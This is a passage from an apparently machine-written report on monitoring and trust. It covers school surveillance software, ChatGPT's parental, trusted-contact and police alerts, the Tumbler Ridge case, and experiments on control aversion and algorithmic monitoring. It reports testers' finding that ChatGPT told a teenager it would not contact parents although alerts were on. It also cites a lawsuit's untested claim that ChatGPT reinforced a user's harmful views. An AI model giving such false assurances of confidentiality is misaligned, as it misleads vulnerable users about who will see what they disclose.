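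Knowing about the monitoring does not always drive pupils away. A middle school pupil near Seattle, who may have been a victim of trafficking, used Gaggle to communicate with staff. The district's former superintendent said the pupil knew that a staff member was reading and wrote there to ask for help. A pupil in that position may find typing easier than knocking on an office door. This works only if the pupil knows about the monitoring and expects the reader to be kind. A school could offer the same thing with a message box that pupils choose to use.

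### Who is watched most

Pupils who own a phone and laptop can keep much of their private life away from the school. Those with only a school laptop have to use it for everything, including late-night searches about their health or their parents. Education Week (2021) reported a warning that poorer pupils may therefore face more surveillance. THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology drew the same conclusion from its survey that year, in which 71% of teachers reported monitoring on school devices and 16% on personal ones.

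In 2025, among teachers whose schools monitored pupils, 90% said the monitoring covered school devices, 29% said it covered personal devices, and about 39% said it continued outside school hours. These surveys don't break down alerts by family income, so the size of the gap in alerts between richer and poorer pupils is unknown.

Using their own computer only partly protects pupils from monitoring. Marana requires every pupil to have a school Google account, even those who decline its laptop. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* notes that 36% of the companies O'Daffer and colleagues studied claim to also monitor pupils' own phones and computers, without making clear how much they see.

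Some of the pupils the software does watch may be more likely than others to set it off. A 2023 study cited by the RAND researchers found that monitoring programs consistently flagged material about race, gender and sexual orientation, including searches for Malcolm X and the Gay Men's Chorus of Washington. Gay and transgender teenagers often look for support online, especially if they can't get it at home. If they have only a school laptop, they may have to choose between going without that support and letting the school see them look for it.

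In many districts, pupils can use a school computer only if their parents accept monitoring, so families who opt out must buy their own, and the district may not allow it. Zoe Reiland's father, who was worried about privacy, asked the Owasso district to let her bring her own laptop, and it refused. He found out that the district used Gaggle's monitoring software only after he made the request.

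## Chatbots that alert parents, chosen contacts or the police

When school software flags what a pupil typed to a chatbot, one company runs the chatbot the pupil confided in and another reports the message. Since September 2025, OpenAI has both run the chatbot and reported what some users tell it. When people describe their troubles to ChatGPT, it replies, and the company may then alert a parent, a contact the user has chosen, or the police.

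Therapists also listen and report, as the Tarasoff case showed. But a therapist who is thinking of warning someone has talked to the patient and can ask whether the threat is serious. At OpenAI, ChatGPT writes the replies, monitoring software flags worrying conversations, and staff who have never spoken to the user decide whether to tell anyone. The user sees only the replies, which can sound like a friend's. When researchers posed as distressed teenagers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT's replies included phrases such as "I'm glad you told me" and often ended with an offer to keep talking.

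### From message to alert

OpenAI announced plans for parental controls on 2 September 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, and launched them on 29 September. A parent and a teenager first have to link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews any case it detects. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) adds that the company does not share the conversation. OpenAI expected some false alarms but thought them better than staying silent. It was still working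 out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

OpenAI launched a version for adults on 7 May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Staff then review the case and aim to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message that says self-harm came up and suggests checking in, but includes no part of the user's chat.

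OpenAI then expanded what it would tell parents. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reported on 18 July that the company would notify parents with linked accounts when it banned their teenager for breaking its rules on violence. On 18 August, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and safeguards for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The announcement included alerts about eating disorders, which began on 10 September.

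Users have very different amounts of control over these alerts:

| | Linked parent | Trusted contact | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to the arrangement | Parent and teenager | Adult user and contact | OpenAI alone decides |
| Main reasons for an alert | Suicide, self-harm, violence, eating disorders | Self-harm | Risk of serious violence to others |
| How the user can stop it | Unlink the accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent | Remove the contact | The user can't |

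Other companies have made similar changes. The chatbot company Character.AI, which has also been blamed for teenagers' suicides, introduced parental controls in March 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Instagram introduced parental alerts in early 2026 (*ChatGPT Adds 'Trusted Contact' Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous*). Some AI mental health apps for teenagers go further. In tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A parent is less likely to miss a call than an email, but the teenager has less time to prepare for the conversation that follows.

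### What happened when researchers tested the alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology. The institute published its assessment of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18, and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the report's web page, discloses that technology companies fund part of the institute's work, including some whose products it tests. Common Sense Media had also advised OpenAI on the original parental controls, and one of its directors had called them "a good starting point".

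Testers entered more than 4,000 prompts between mid-July and late September, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. The prompts covered many topics besides alerts, including homework and relationships.

In one experiment, testers tried to find the point at which a chatbot would alert a parent. They created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four invented teenagers, one who was suicidal, one who was harming herself and two who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every one contained explicit disclosures, but the parents' accounts received no alerts.

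The testers did receive alerts on two other accounts, both registered to 13-year-olds, which they used for a much longer series of mental health prompts:

| | Before ChatGPT for Teens | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts entered | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | Under an hour for each |

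The figure of two alerts from 450 prompts makes the system's detection look worse than it was. All the prompts came from one supposed child, and a parent doesn't need 251 emails. Many of the 251 also concerned conditions such as psychosis, which the alerts don't cover. On the later account, the parent heard about both self-harm and disordered eating within an hour of the testing on each topic. The system's weakness was that it didn't repeat either alert as the conversations continued, so a parent who overlooked the first email got no second one. Neither email gave the time of the conversation that had caused it.

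The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying. The institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is, so a teenager who has only ever asked about homework could disclose a crisis without triggering an alert. That may be right, but the new accounts were also free, while the account that produced the two later alerts was paid. The testing that led to the paid account's self-harm alert took place on 28 August, only three days into that round. Unless the testers had been using the account beforehand, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that alerts require weeks of troubling messages.

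OpenAI offered another explanation after seeing a draft. It told the institute that alerts don't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it has since added this to its help pages. A representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said the company uses this time to check the parent's identity, so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong parent or "a bad actor". Once the accounts are linked, it promises alerts in less than an hour.

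The institute checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion, but the report doesn't give the number in each group. If most of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours, OpenAI's explanation fails. If only two or three had, the experiment doesn't show much about how the alerts normally work.

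OpenAI also objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. That might excuse some missing alerts about eating disorders, but parents had supposedly been able to get alerts about suicide for almost a year.

The experiment on new accounts suggests that OpenAI often fails to alert parents when it should. These tests can't show how often it alerts the parents of teenagers who are safe, or what share of its alerts are correct, and there are no figures for either. OpenAI could supply these figures, since its reviewers presumably record their decisions, but according to the institute it has published no safety data on individual features.

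### "We won't contact your parents"

The most troubling result for trust is that ChatGPT's replies led teenagers to expect confidentiality. On 17 September 2026, ChatGPT replied that it was nonjudgmental and would not contact parents, even though the account was registered to a 16-year-old and linked to a parent with alerts switched on.

That could be true in a narrow sense, because OpenAI's staff decide whether to send the alert, but a 16-year-old is unlikely to draw that distinction. In the earlier experiment, doctors who explained the limits of confidentiality put off some of the Californian pupils, but those pupils knew what the doctors might disclose. A teenager who believes ChatGPT's reply may confide more, and then discover from a worried parent that the promise was false. That fails Baier's test, since the teenager's openness depends on not knowing what the company does. Correcting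 the reply would also be easier than detecting suicidal thoughts.

Trusted Contact handles this better. OpenAI warns the user that it may send an alert and encourages them to speak to the contact first, much as therapists are advised to discuss a warning with the patient. The company's description of parental alerts doesn't include this step.

### Tumbler Ridge

The strongest case for more reporting to the police comes from Canada. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

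OpenAI explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, writes that its automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. They had to judge whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

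Some staff apparently disagreed. About a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting by the law firm Edelson. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the government of British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that no court has tested these allegations.

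The public still can't judge how obvious the danger was. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, describes the messages only as violent scenarios. In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had banned the account over talk of attacking a real shopping mall, but The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes that the article doesn't describe its sources. OpenAI has refused to give the conversations to the provincial government. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), it is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce records. The police say every company they asked for information has complied.

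If Mother Jones is right, it is hard to see why nobody at OpenAI called the police. Yet eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so OpenAI's reviewers may have been correct that an attack wasn't imminent. In that case the threshold was at fault, because it gave the company no way to deal with someone who was dangerous but not about to act. Banning Van Rootselaar's account didn't fill that gap, because OpenAI told nobody who could have helped, and she had a second account that the company discovered only after the police had named her.

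The province argues in its lawsuit that one call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". That could have happened only if the police had taken the warning seriously and found an effective way to respond. In the Tarasoff case, they detained the patient and then released him. To judge OpenAI's decision fairly, we would also need to know how many similar accounts its reviewers saw that month and how many of those users never hurt anyone.

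### What changed afterwards

OpenAI has loosened its rules for contacting the police. O'Leary writes that the company began revising them some months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral, and the company says that if it discovered Van Rootselaar's account today, it would refer it to the police. It also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at recognising banned users who return, and periodically review the sensitivity of its automated systems.

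The old threshold resembled the narrower duty-to-warn laws, such as Arizona's. The new one should catch more people like Van Rootselaar, but it will also catch more people who are writing fiction, venting or asking about the news. O'Leary's letter doesn't say how many people OpenAI refers to the police or what the police then do.

Canadian law has not changed yet. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on 10 June, would require chatbot companies to have "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations" and would let the government set the details later by regulation. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* explains that companies would also have to publish any procedure they have for reporting serious risks to the police, and how often they use it. A new regulator could advise them on when to report to the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety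 regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

The publication rule may be the most useful part. It would let outsiders see how many people each company reports, but someone would have to follow up the cases to find out how many reports were justified.

Parliament had still not passed the bill on 19 November, when The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reported a paediatrician's plea to hurry. Once the bill passes, setting up the regulator should take about 18 months, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports.

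Opponents think the bill will make companies report too much. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, an opinion article, argues that vague duties and large fines strongly encourage companies to report when in doubt. The incentive is real, since a company that fails to report a killer faces lawsuits and bad publicity, while one that sends the police to a harmless novelist will probably face only a complaint from the novelist. The Department of Justice Canada's constitutional statement on the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

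### Missed warnings and false alarms

Missed warnings about suicide may be far more common than missed warnings about shootings. Alice Carrier died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025, more than a year after first telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. Her mother is suing OpenAI and alleges that ChatGPT at first directed Alice to seek help but later reinforced harmful views and drew her into isolation. The court hasn't tested those claims. But a friend or relative who had known even roughly what Alice was typing would have had a year to act.

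The number of people involved makes human review difficult. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users expressed a risk of suicide or self-harm. ChatGPT now has over a billion weekly users, so the same share would be about 1.5 million people every week. Only some of them have a linked parent or a trusted contact, but a small team of reviewers could still read only a fraction of those conversations, so the software has to discard most cases before a person sees them. That may be why alerts were so rare in the institute's tests, even though OpenAI says it prefers false alarms to silence.

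Violence is rarer than suicidal thoughts, so alerts about it are more likely to be wrong, for the same reason that most alerts were wrong in the invented school district. A therapist can reduce such errors by asking questions. Before August 2026, ChatGPT also asked a question in nearly all its replies to the institute's most serious mental health prompts, often about whether the person was safe at that moment. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, it did so in 13% of replies. The new teen settings may not be responsible, because the model itself may have changed over the same weeks. Either way, the reviewers have less information when deciding whether someone is in danger.

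Keeping the conversation private also makes a false alarm harder to clear up. A school counsellor can open a flagged essay and see that it is schoolwork. A parent who learns only that self-harm came up has to rely on the teenager's explanation, and may not believe it after an alert. The institute wants alerts to include the time and more detail. That would help parents respond, but it would take away some of the privacy that may have persuaded the teenager to link the accounts.

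### Dangerous homes and police at the door

Some teenagers are in distress because of a parent. One of the institute's four invented teenagers lived with an abusive father she was afraid of. The institute counted the lack of an alert about her as a failure like the others, even though an alert could have gone to him. OpenAI's identity checks, which are meant to confirm that an adult is the right parent, can't establish whether that parent is safe.

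A teenager in that position can in theory refuse to link accounts, but an abusive parent may insist, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager later unlinks them. A reviewer who suspects abuse needs someone other than the parent to tell, such as a child protection service. OpenAI's announcement of the parental controls describes no such option apart from unfinished plans to involve emergency services.

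Calling the police instead carries the same risks as it does after a school alert, and the officers would know even less about the teenager, because nobody at OpenAI has met them. A teacher can tell officers that a pupil is autistic or frightened of uniforms. A police visit may still be better than nothing if someone is about to die and no one else can reach them, but it is a poor response to someone who has had suicidal thoughts for months and needs treatment.

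A chatbot can also help without alerting anyone, by encouraging the teenager to tell a trusted adult. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT did this for 87% of serious mental health prompts before the launch and 94% after it, though the share of replies naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The teenager can choose which adult to tell, which matters a great deal if one parent is violent. But a teenager who ignores the advice remains alone with the problem.

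### Alerts that people choose

Someone who sets up a trusted contact chooses, while well enough to do so, who should hear about a later crisis. They know roughly what would cause an alert and what it would contain, and they can change their mind. The contact has agreed to help. This arrangement is close to Baier's description of trust. A police referral may be justified, but OpenAI alone decides whether to make it, and the user has agreed to it only in the sense that they accepted the terms of service.

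Parental alerts fall somewhere between the two. A 17-year-old who invites a parent to link accounts chooses the arrangement about as freely as an adult does, but a 13-year-old whose parent makes it a condition of having a phone does not. OpenAI would record the same accepted invitation in both cases.

Trusted Contact protects only people who choose to nominate someone. It leaves out people with nobody to nominate, who may be at greatest risk, and people who feel fine when the option appears and never return to it. It also would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because it covers only self-harm and someone planning a murder is unlikely to volunteer for an alert. These gaps are a reason to keep some reporting without the user's consent for serious threats to other people. The case is weaker for adults who are a danger only to themselves, because an adult who learns that OpenAI may call someone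 without asking can stop mentioning suicide.

### Whether people confide less

None of the studies or company documents described here compared what people told chatbots before and after alerts began. The fear that users will stop confiding in chatbots is therefore based on evidence from other settings, such as the survey of girls at Wisconsin clinics, which recorded their intentions rather than their behavior.

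The answer may also be different for chatbots than for clinics. Someone who no longer trusts a therapist may wait months for another, while someone who no longer trusts ChatGPT can open a different chatbot within a minute, possibly one with weaker safeguards and no alerts. But some people might talk to a friend instead, which would be an improvement. The institute worries that teenagers already depend too much on ChatGPT for company. A fall in the number of people confiding in it could therefore be good or bad, depending on who or what they turn to instead.

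OpenAI could use its own records to compare how often teenagers mention self-harm before and after they link their accounts, with unlinked teenagers over the same months as a control group. But families that link accounts may already be worried, and the records don't include what teenagers type elsewhere. An anonymous survey could cover that, and should also cover whether teenagers know the alerts exist. ChatGPT can generate replies denying that parents will hear anything, so teenagers might keep mentioning self-harm as often as before only because they believe those replies.

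## Experiments on being checked by a person or an algorithm

In clinics and schools, monitoring comes with reminders, phone calls or extra staff, so it is hard to isolate the effect of being watched. An experimenter can keep everything else the same and change whether people are checked, or whether a person or an algorithm checks them. Most of these experiments study students or workers under an employer or similar authority.

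### A minimum of ten points

Falk and Kosfeld (2004), in *Distrust*, had students in Zurich play a game in pairs. One student, the agent, starts with 120 points, and the other, the principal, starts with none. The agent gives up some number of points, x, and the principal receives twice as many:

agent's payoff = 120 − x

principal's payoff = 2x

If the agent gives up 40 points, both end with 80. Before the agent chooses, the principal can either leave the choice open or require the agent to give up at least 10, which guarantees the principal 20 points. Each pair played once, for real money, and the instructions did not mention trust.

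In theory, the principal can't lose by imposing the minimum. A selfish agent will give 10 instead of nothing, and an agent who wants a fair split will give 40 either way.

The 72 agents said what they would do in each case before learning what the principal had decided. On average they gave 23.0 points when free to choose and 17.5 under the minimum, so controlling the agent cut the principal's average payoff from 46 points to 35. The averages hide very different reactions:

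| Type of agent | Share | Points given freely | Points given under the minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gave less when controlled | 57% | 32.3 | 18.7 |
| Gave as little as possible both times | 18% | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| Gave something freely, and no less when controlled | 21% | 20.3 | 21.0 |
| Others | 4% | 8.3 | 16.3 |

Falk and Kosfeld call the first group control-averse. The minimum gained about 10 points from each selfish agent and lost nearly 14 from each control-averse one. At those rates, control would produce a net gain only if selfish agents outnumbered control-averse ones by more than about four to three. In Zurich, 13 agents were selfish and 41 were control-averse.

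To test whether agents disliked the minimum itself, whoever set it, Falk and Kosfeld had another 36 agents play with a minimum of 10 set by the rules instead of the principal. These agents gave 28.7 points on average, and only 25% gave the minimum, compared with 53% when the principal imposed it. Two very generous agents pulled up the average, but the median was also higher (20 points, compared with 10). The same limit did much less harm when agents couldn't take it as a sign of the principal's opinion of them.

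That is some support for observing every tuberculosis patient instead of singling out the ones who look unreliable. But the comparison is imperfect because agents in the main game answered both questions side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the principal's choice and encouraged them to punish it.

Afterwards, 86% of the agents agreed that imposing the minimum signalled distrust. The figure was 93% among the control-averse agents, which means that about three-quarters of the others agreed too. Those others had not given less, so people can evidently feel distrusted without changing their behaviour. Falk and Kosfeld advise caution about these answers because the question itself mentioned distrust.

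The version of the study published in 2006 used minimums of 5, 10 and 20, and the principal's payoff did not consistently rise or fall as control got tighter. The 2004 paper had anticipated something like this. A minimum of 40 would guarantee the principal 80 points however resentful the agent felt. A low minimum, like a pillbox, is weak control, which causes offence and secures very little.

Most principals (71%) let the agent choose freely. Those who imposed the minimum expected to get 19.4 points, compared with 25.7 among the others, and their expectation was roughly right. But they never saw what the same agents would have given freely, so the low figure seemed to confirm their suspicions. Similarly, a clinic that watches all its patients take their pills can't learn which of them would have taken the pills anyway.

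### How well the result has held up

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low and medium levels of control four times, with 476 students in all. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but usually not by enough to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum. The original study therefore seems to have found a real reaction but overestimated the harm it does. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe results on this point from laboratories in different countries as mixed.

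Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. This time the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. Neither generosity nor resentment cost participants any money, and there were probably fewer selfish agents for a minimum to restrain because being generous was free. Surveys that ask people to imagine being monitored may therefore exaggerate how much they would actually hold back. The survey-based predictions of teenage pregnancies in Texas were wrong in the same direction.

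The evidence for the hidden cost is even weaker in real work. *Is There a 'Hidden Cost of Control' in Naturally-Occurring Markets?*, a field experiment with data from nearly 3,000 households, found little sign that control backfired, even though the workers returned favours.

One reason may be who took part in the studies. Wiederhold and Riener (2016) point out that people who hate being controlled are unlikely to apply to a controlling firm, and more likely to resign if they join one. A clinic can lose staff in this way, but a laboratory experiment can't, because it assigns participants to be controlled.

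### When the observer is an algorithm

In Falk and Kosfeld's game, a person decided to impose control. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) asked whether people react differently when the observer is an algorithm. In their first study, 107 American adults wrote about a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them, and about a time when a person had done so. They then rated how much autonomy they had felt and how much they had wanted to resist, for example by avoiding or gaming the monitoring.

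In the second study, 157 students worked in groups on Zoom to think of themes for a theme park. Some groups believed that a research assistant was watching them, and others believed that an AI was. The supposed AI was only a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, the observer told the groups that they weren't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for the park.

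The assistant in that study had met the students and spoke to them, while the supposed AI sent text. A third study, with 117 participants, removed these differences by having both observers appear as a name without video, stay throughout and send written messages. In the fourth, 814 adults imagined selling by phone while an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. The purpose was either to evaluate the sellers or to give them feedback to help them improve.

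| Study and measure | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Remembered monitoring: autonomy (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 3.32 |
| 1. Remembered monitoring: wish to resist (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 2.93 |
| 2. Theme park: criticised the monitoring | 31% | 7% |
| 2. Theme park: ideas listed alone | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| 3. Closer match: autonomy (1 to 7) | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| 3. Closer match: criticised the monitoring | 12% | 0% |
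| 3. Closer match: ideas listed alone | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 4. Calls used for evaluation: autonomy (1 to 7) | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| 4. Calls used for evaluation: intention to quit (1 to 7) | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| 4. Calls used for development: autonomy (1 to 7) | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| 4. Calls used for development: intention to quit (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.55 |

In the first three studies, every difference is unfavorable to the algorithm and statistically significant. In the fourth, only the difference in autonomy under evaluation is statistically significant.

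The first study is the hardest to interpret, because people may have compared an exam watched by software with a chat with their manager, and those situations differ in much more than who is observing. The theme park studies are easier to interpret. Schlund and Zitek think people expect an algorithm to ignore context and misread them, so they feel they must behave in a narrow range of ways. One student complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate". The complaint was justified, because a timetable determined the AI's verdict. The human assistant followed the same timetable but received much less criticism.

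Politeness could explain part of that. A student may hesitate to criticise a named research assistant in a form that the assistant's colleagues will read, but can insult an AI feed freely. The drop in ideas is harder to explain this way. Schlund and Zitek treat it as a form of resistance, but their third study gives little support for this, because feeling less autonomy did not predict listing fewer ideas. They suggest that the supposed AI may have made people uneasy or distracted them. The studies had no group without an observer, so they can't show whether either kind of monitoring was worse than none.

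Presenting the monitoring as developmental raised participants' sense of autonomy from 2.49 to 3.18 under the algorithm, but only from 2.85 to 3.03 under the person, and the algorithm's disadvantage disappeared. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use such a tool to support people, but participants only imagined the job, and nobody later used the feedback against them. Schlund and Zitek warn of "extensive backlash" if an organisation calls monitoring developmental and then uses it to evaluate people. Staff on the Ethiopian pillbox scheme could be accused of the same thing if they described it purely as support, because a patient could be returned to daily observation on the basis of its record.

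These results are also dated. Schlund and Zitek say they ran the studies before tools such as ChatGPT were publicly available, when most people had never talked with an AI that seemed to understand what they meant. Someone who now talks to a chatbot every day may not expect an algorithm to miss context, or may know from experience what mistakes it makes.

A more recent survey of 435 European online workers, conducted in three waves, suggests that the worry about context persists. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue that whether workers comply with algorithmic surveillance, alter it or resist it depends partly on how far it strips their behaviour of its context. The survey can't establish cause as an experiment can, and it didn't compare algorithmic surveillance with observation by a person.

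### When people prefer the machine

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments that point the opposite way. Participants were more willing to accept tracking of their behaviour at work by technology alone than by humans. They expected less negative judgement from a machine, which led them to expect more autonomy.

The two sets of results may differ partly because the algorithm had a different role in each. Schlund and Zitek's students had just received criticism from it, while Raveendhran and Fast asked people whether they would accept tracking that involved no human. Schlund and Zitek also think the algorithm does better when it offers feedback than when it evaluates. That distinction can't fully explain the results, because Raveendhran and Fast varied the stated purpose of tracking in one experiment and people still preferred the technology.

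People may not prefer being monitored by an algorithm if it alerts a human. The algorithm's advantage in these experiments was that nobody else would see the data, but the systems that monitor patients, pupils and chatbot users are designed to alert someone. Schlund and Zitek report that Raveendhran and Fast found people felt less autonomy when an algorithm tracked them and a human gave the feedback than when the algorithm did both. Having a person review alerts makes them more accurate, but this finding suggests it could also make the monitoring feel worse.

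The same reasoning applies to confiding. Raveendhran and Fast cite a study in which people were more willing to disclose sensitive things about themselves when they believed the virtual human interviewing them on a screen was automated. They also cite a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, in which people disclosed more to a computer than face to face. If people open up to ChatGPT because no human is listening, telling them that staff may read the conversation and call a parent removes that reason to confide. But these studies compare human and automated interviewers, so they don't show how much people would hold back from a machine that only sometimes reports them.

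### Monitoring at work

Laboratory games last minutes, while some employers have monitored staff for decades. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pools 70 samples from laboratories and workplaces. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---:|
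| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 |

The first two correlations are small. A correlation of 0.1 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. The performance figure weakens employers' case for monitoring more, because they usually justify it by saying that it makes people work better.

Counterproductive behaviour means breaking an organisation's rules or working against it, for example by wasting its resources or humiliating a colleague. Monitored employees did slightly more of this, although monitoring is meant to reduce it. One explanation is that they see monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate. Falk and Kosfeld quote the memoirs of David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, who worked at General Electric in the 1930s. The company guarded its tools so closely that many employees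 "set out to prove it justified" by stealing them. Packard was explaining why his own company was better, so his account may be biased. In workplaces, the cause may also run the other way, since a firm with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras.

How an employer monitors workers also seems to matter. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Siegel and colleagues' results suggest that performance targets and feedback may worsen monitoring's effects on satisfaction and stress. This seems to conflict with the benefit of developmental feedback in Schlund and Zitek's fourth study, though feedback at work often comes from someone who also decides on pay.

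Some monitoring is associated with better work. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye?*, found that call quality was higher when employees were assessed more often. The quality scores probably came from the same system that monitored the employees, so they may partly have learned what scores well. Siegel and colleagues also cite a study of airline captains who cut their fuel use, especially when they had a target to meet. Fuel use is harder to game than call quality because it is a physical quantity.

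### Employers and carers

The stakes in the experiments were low. Falk and Kosfeld's students earned about $19 for 40 minutes, and most of Schlund and Zitek's took part for extra credit. Resentment would probably affect behavior less in a clinic than it did in these experiments, because a patient who gives up on treatment may die, while a student who lists fewer rides for an imaginary theme park loses nothing.

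Other features of the experiments could hide harm. The pairs in Zurich were strangers who played once, so they had no relationship to damage. The economist Bruno Frey has argued that monitoring is less likely to backfire on distant employees. If he is right, checking should do more harm between a patient and a nurse who know each other. Siegel and colleagues also conclude that laboratory studies probably understate how strongly monitoring is related to satisfaction and stress at work. But the experiments could also hide a benefit, because Phumeza Tisile and her nurses built trust through a period of checking, and strangers who play once have no chance to do that.

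The largest difference between Falk and Kosfeld's game and tuberculosis treatment is who benefits. In the game, the agent pays for everything the principal receives, so an agent who feels insulted can respond by giving less and keep more money. A tuberculosis patient takes the pills mainly for their own sake, and skipping them out of resentment would mostly hurt the patient. Telling a nurse about a missed dose is more like the game, because it helps the clinic and may bring the patient a scolding or a home visit. A patient who feels distrusted may therefore keep taking the pills but stop admitting to missed doses.

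## What the cases share, where they differ and what they imply for design

Monitoring may change what people admit without changing what they do, so a comparison of the cases has to cover relationships as well as results. The first table shows how each arrangement works. It omits the laboratory experiments because their participants didn't need help.

| Case | Who asked for it | Who gets the reports | What can follow | Can the person leave? |
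|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT | Health service | Observer and clinic | Tracing, home visits, in New York detention | Officially rarely, though some staff allow self-treatment |
| 99DOTS | Health service | Clinic staff | Text, call, home visit | Can stop calling, but that prompts follow-up |
| Pillboxes and labels | Researchers and health services, with consent | Clinic staff | Text, call, home visit, in some schemes DOT | Yes, in the trials |
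| AI-reviewed video (Shenzhen) | District health service | Health worker | Phone call | No evidence |
| Therapists' duty to warn | Courts and legislatures | Police or possible victim | Warning, detention, commitment | Yes, by leaving therapy |
| Telling parents about clinic visits | Legislators | Parents | Whatever the parent decides | Yes, by staying away |
| School software | School | Staff, sometimes parents or police | Conversation, discipline, hospital, arrest | Partly, with a private device and account |
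| ChatGPT alerts | User, family or OpenAI | Chosen contact, parent or police | A message to check in, or police action | Yes for contacts and parents, no for police |

The second table gives the results. "No evidence" marks a question that the available studies did not test.

| Case | Accuracy | Outcomes | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT | No evidence | Cure rates similar to self-treatment | Mixed in interviews, and the trials did not measure it |
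| 99DOTS | 70% sensitivity and 61% specificity for taking medicine | No clear change | Mixed in India, warm in a Ugandan survey |
| Pillboxes and labels | Good in one Chinese urine study of pillboxes | No clear change in the large trials, better in Tibet | 69% to 100% of surveyed users felt more connected |
| AI-reviewed video | 88% sensitivity and 73% specificity, judged against specialists | No clear change, without randomisation | No direct evidence, though patients reported more side effects |
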